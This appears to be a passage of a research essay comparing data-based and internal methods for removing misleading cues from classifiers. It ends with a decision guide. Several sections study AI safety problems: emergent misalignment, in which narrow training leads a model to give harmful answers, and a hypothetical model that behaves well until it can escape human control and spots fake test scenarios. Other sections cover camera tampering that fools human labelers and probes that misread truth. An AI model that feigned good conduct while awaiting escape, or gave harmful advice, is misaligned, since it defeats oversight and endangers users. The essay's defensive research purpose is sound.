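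DivDis depends heavily on the mix of unlabeled examples. If they contain equal numbers of female nurses, male nurses, female professors and male professors, a perfect gender head and a perfect profession head are independent, and the penalty is zero. If 90% of the people fit the stereotype, the two heads agree 90% of the time, and the penalty pushes them away from the right answers. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that accuracy fell by up to 30 points as the mix moved away from the best one. If the unlabeled data contain no counterexamples, DivDis can do no better than chance, so it can't solve the hard form.

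### When no counterexamples exist

Marks's example of missing counterexamples is a classifier trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. All the X-rays with pneumonia come from hospital A and all those without it come from hospital B, so the classifier learns to recognize the hospital. Collecting counterexamples might mean moving sick patients between hospitals.

The example resembles a real case cited in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026), in which a pneumonia model relied on image markers that differed between hospitals. The markers only correlated with how common pneumonia was, so some counterexamples probably existed and balancing might have helped.

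In Marks's extreme version, an eraser fitted on the X-rays would fail for the same reason as one fitted on male professors and female nurses. SHIFT might work if the classifier relied on something recognizable, such as a hospital's marker, but cropping out the marker might work too. SHIFT would have a clearer advantage if the cue were recognizable but impossible to crop out, such as the contrast of one hospital's scanner. An engineer could also try to estimate a "hospital" direction from X-rays of broken wrists taken at both hospitals, though it might not work on chest X-rays.

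Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, tested a targeted method called BEE with all the counterexamples removed. Using CLIP's shared space for images and texts, BEE trains a linear classifier on the images' vectors, starting each class's weights at the vector for the class's name. It then takes phrases from captions of the training images, discards those related to any class, and scores each remaining phrase c for each class k:

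score = w_k · c − lowest w_j · c among all classes j

Here w_k is the list of trained weights for class k, and c is the phrase's vector. A high score means the phrase counts much more toward one class than toward another. To correct the classifier, the researchers retrained it with a penalty on these differences.

The table shows worst-group accuracy. Group DRO is a standard method that minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst.

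| Training method | Birds | Celebrities' hair color | Offensive comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43.2% | 9.6% | 18.6% |
| Group DRO | 38.9% | 8.1% | 18.7% |
| Penalty on random phrases | 46.6% | 9.4% | 19.1% |
| Penalty on BEE's phrases | 57.9% | 10.4% | 31.3% |

Group DRO didn't help because the groups it is meant to protect were missing from the training data. BEE did better on birds and comments, which supports Marks's argument. But it barely helped with hair color, where gender is the misleading cue. BEE's phrases for "not blond" included "man" and "actor", so it had found the cue, but identifying a cue isn't always enough to remove it. The comparison also includes no data-based method, such as pasting the birds onto other backgrounds, that can work without real counterexamples.

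Delzer and Bender compared methods on images with very few counterexamples. Methods that use explanations of the model's decisions generally beat Group DRO and retraining the last layer. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation was the most consistent. It generates edited images that would change the model's decision and adds them to the training data, so it is a hybrid of the targeted and data-based approaches. All the other methods needed group labels. The researchers found it hard to choose reliable settings for any method because they had so few counterexamples to validate on.

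### When nobody knows the cue

An engineer can't delete a cue from the data without knowing what it is, and a targeted method such as BEE can help find it. In a version of CLIP trained to recognize 1,000 categories of objects, BEE found a link between "firemen" and the category "fire truck". Păduraru and colleagues then generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen, none of which contained a truck. The model recognized every peafowl in the first set, but in the second it recognized only 5.3% and classified 93.4% of the pictures as fire trucks.

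Engineers can also look for unknown cues in the data. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a search of text datasets for any attribute a that changes the probability of a label y:

P(y | a) ≠ P(y)

A second step tests whether the classifier relies on the attribute. In the nurse-and-professor data, the search should flag both "she" and "patients", but "patients" is a legitimate clue to nursing. So someone still has to decide which attributes are irrelevant, as in SHIFT.

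If the training data contain some counterexamples, an engineer may not need to identify the cue. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) makes the same small change to every training input of a fully trained model and records which predictions flip. The model classifies typical examples by a shared rule, such as "water means waterbird", but has to fit the exceptions one by one, so their predictions flip much more often. Giving the examples that flipped more weight in training raised worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs from 57.3% to 80.8% without using group labels, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known.

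Not knowing the cue is therefore a weak reason to use a targeted method if the data contains counterexamples. If it doesn't, Kumar's method has no fragile examples to find, and inspecting the model becomes much more attractive.

### When the cue isn't in particular words

Some unwanted traits depend on the meaning of a text and have no obvious words to delete. One example is *emergent misalignment*, which researchers found in 2025. Training a language model to write insecure code can make it answer unrelated questions harmfully, for example by suggesting self-harm. The training examples contain only code, so there is no list of harmful words to remove.

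In 2025, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues used *concept ablation fine-tuning* to keep a model from relying on unwanted concepts. They chose directions in the model's vectors that represented those concepts and projected them out during training, so the model had to learn the task without them. They tested the method on two multiple-choice tasks with a misleading cue and on insecure code. On insecure code, it made misaligned answers up to ten times less common without degrading performance on the training task. The method was meant to change what the model learns from a fixed dataset, so this result doesn't show whether adding data would work as well.

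Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared internal methods with added data in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They trained Qwen models on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. A good method had to let the model learn the narrow bad behavior while preventing harmful answers elsewhere. This goal is strange in practice, but it tests whether a method removes only what it is supposed to.

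One targeted method adds a *persona vector* to a model's internal vectors during training and stops adding it afterwards. This vector is the average difference between the model's internal vectors when it is told to be evil and when it is told to be helpful. Because the vector already supplies the "evil" part, training needs to change the model's weights less to produce it.

The data-based method mixes in ordinary questions with good answers, equal to 5% of the training data. To choose the most useful examples, the researchers scored each by

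(loss of misaligned models − loss of the aligned model) / (loss of the aligned model + ε)

where ε is a small constant that keeps the score stable. A high score means that the good answer is much less likely to come from a misaligned model. They took the misaligned models from the other domains, so the method didn't require seeing the new dataset in advance. They also removed refusals, which had made the trained models less coherent.

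The table gives averages over the four datasets for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Misaligned answers elsewhere | Narrow bad behavior learned | Incoherent answers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Random good examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| Selected good examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

Both the persona vector and the selected examples nearly eliminated misaligned answers. The selected examples left the intended behavior intact, while the persona vector suppressed more than a third of it but kept answers more coherent. In a separate test, reinforcement learning raised a smaller model's accuracy on math problems from 66% to 91%. Accuracy reached 91% to 94% with randomly chosen good examples, but with a persona vector it stayed at 66% or fell to 38%, depending on the vector's strength. The table's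 figures come from single runs, so small differences mean little, but there is no sign that the targeted method is better overall.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) further supports the data-based approach. Training a misaligned model on a small number of correct answers suppressed the misalignment, even when the answers came from a different domain. According to the paper, other kinds of misalignment may be harder to fix.

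A more selective targeted method might do better than a persona vector. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) identified 20 autoencoder features that could both cause and reduce misalignment in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. During training, they penalized the model only when it strengthened these features in the harmful direction. Averaged over six domains, misalignment fell by 93%, while performance on the intended task fell by 4.1% and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 points. The method beat four others, including persona vectors, but none of the four added training data.

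With longer training, the misalignment returned. Ustaomeroglu and Qu traced this mainly to other features in the same layer, which the penalty didn't cover. Added examples raise the training loss on misaligned answers whichever features produce them, so their effect may last longer. Nobody has compared the two methods over equally long training.

These experiments fit Marks's general rule. People can easily recognize harmful answers, so they can find data that discourages them. BLOCK-EM also depends on recognizing harmful answers, because the researchers found the features by first training a misaligned model and testing its answers. The targeted methods make most sense when someone can't add even a small amount of data.

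### How much of this can a language model write?

Language models can now write many of the missing examples. Kaczér and colleagues used datasets in which Claude had written 6,000 good and 6,000 bad answers for each kind of advice, and writing biographies of male nurses should be no harder. An engineer could add such biographies to the training set or use them to fit an eraser. For gender in English biographies, a complete lack of counterexamples therefore now occurs mostly in artificial tests. Rewriting a whole text can also remove cues that don't correspond to single words.

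*Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) uses an image generator to edit images so that a classifier changes its decision. If the edit changes something irrelevant to the class, the classifier was relying on a misleading cue, and the edited image can be used to train it to ignore that cue.

Generated data solve the problem only if the generator can separate the cue from the task. For example, to produce a healthy X-ray from hospital A, it must distinguish details specific to the hospital from signs of disease. If it was trained on the same confounded X-rays, it may remove the hospital's marker along with the pneumonia.

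Marks describes a harder case from AI safety, in which a model behaves well only until it is certain that it can escape human control. Engineers can write test scenarios in which escape seems possible, but the model may detect that they are fake. Training on more scenarios, even if they are easy to generate, wouldn't show whether the model had become trustworthy or was still waiting for a real chance to escape.

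### When people can't label the examples

Sometimes examples that would distinguish two classifiers exist, but nobody knows the correct labels. Suppose a classifier has to predict whether a diamond is still in a vault, and people can check only through cameras. One classifier might track the diamond and another the camera footage. They agree unless someone tampers with the cameras, and in those cases people would give the wrong label. DivDis could train a head for each, but nobody could reliably label the examples needed to choose between them.

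Marks considers this a promising case for inspecting a model's features. A classifier that relies on the cameras should have features for cameras that affect its answers, while one that tracks the diamond needs them much less. So a person might be able to recognize the bad classifier without knowing whether any particular diamond is there.

The argument is much weaker when the two explanations have similar meanings. Suppose one classifier identifies true statements and another identifies statements that intelligent people believe. Marks expects that SHIFT could find the important features in both, but that people would be unable to tell a feature for "true" from one for "true according to smart humans". On statements that people can check, both features would be active on the same texts, so people would have the same difficulty telling the features apart as they had with the classifiers.

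*Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear probes for a concept often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that are only correlated with the concept. A probe for truth could therefore score perfectly on statements that people can check, yet detect whether people believe a statement rather than whether it is true.

Marks suggested interpreting a feature by its connections to other features rather than only by the texts that activate it. This could help, but it is still a research proposal. The nurse-and-professor result is weak evidence for it because "she" and "nurse" are so easy to tell apart. The strongest theoretical reason to want a targeted method is that some examples can't be labeled, but this reason has the least experimental support.

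### When the model is frozen or serves many tasks

An engineer who can't retrain a model may still be able to edit its vectors, as Karvonen and Marks did in the hiring experiment. Delzer and Bender describe a similar edit for image models. It moves every vector to the average position of images without the misleading cue, rather than to the midpoint between two groups. If the rest of the network already handles those images well, it may not need retraining.

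The edit applies to every image, so it can't keep the cue for some classes and remove it for others. If the whole network is later trained further, the layers before the edit can learn to represent the cue in another direction, so Delzer and Bender advise training only the layers after the edit.

An engineer can still use a data-based method with a frozen model by editing the inputs, as Matton and colleagues do. Their method requires extra computation for every input, whereas a projection requires almost none.

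The case for erasure is stronger when many teams will use the same representation. Balancing the data for one classifier does little for the next, as Orgad and colleagues found when they retrained last layers. An eraser protects every later classifier that its guarantee covers. But mistakes also do more harm when the representation is shared. A hospital might want gender removed from vectors that help it choose staff but kept in vectors that help it diagnose patients, and one eraser can't do both.

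### A short decision guide

The table suggests what to try first. An engineer should still compare it with the simplest alternative on the task at hand.

| Situation | What to try first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled examples exist for every group | Balance the data or retrain the last layer | Kirichenko and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on hair color from 46.9% to 88.3% |
| Counterexamples exist, but nobody knows the cue | Give more weight to fragile training examples | Kumar came within 5 points of using true group labels |
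| Counterexamples exist without labels | DivDis, then label a few disagreements | Lee and colleagues needed only four labels, but Benoit and colleagues found that the mix of unlabeled data matters |
| No counterexamples, and the cue is a known set of words | Delete or swap the words | Hua's deletion test matched SHIFT on nurses and professors |
| No counterexamples, and nobody knows the cue | Inspect the model with SHIFT or BEE | Marks and colleagues matched the oracle classifier, while Păduraru and colleagues had mixed results |
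| Training teaches an unwanted trait that people can recognize | Add selected good examples | Kaczér and colleagues cut misaligned answers by 94% and preserved the intended task |
| Nobody can add data to that training | Block or ablate the unwanted features | Ustaomeroglu and Qu cut misalignment by 93%, but it returned with longer training |
| People can't label the decisive examples | Inspect features, if the two explanations differ clearly in meaning | Marks's argument, without a direct test |
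| Nobody can retrain the model | Project out a direction from paired texts, or average over edited inputs | Karvonen and Marks for projection, Matton and colleagues for averaging |
| Others will train new classifiers on the vectors | Erase the concept from the vectors | Orgad and colleagues found that bias returned after balancing |
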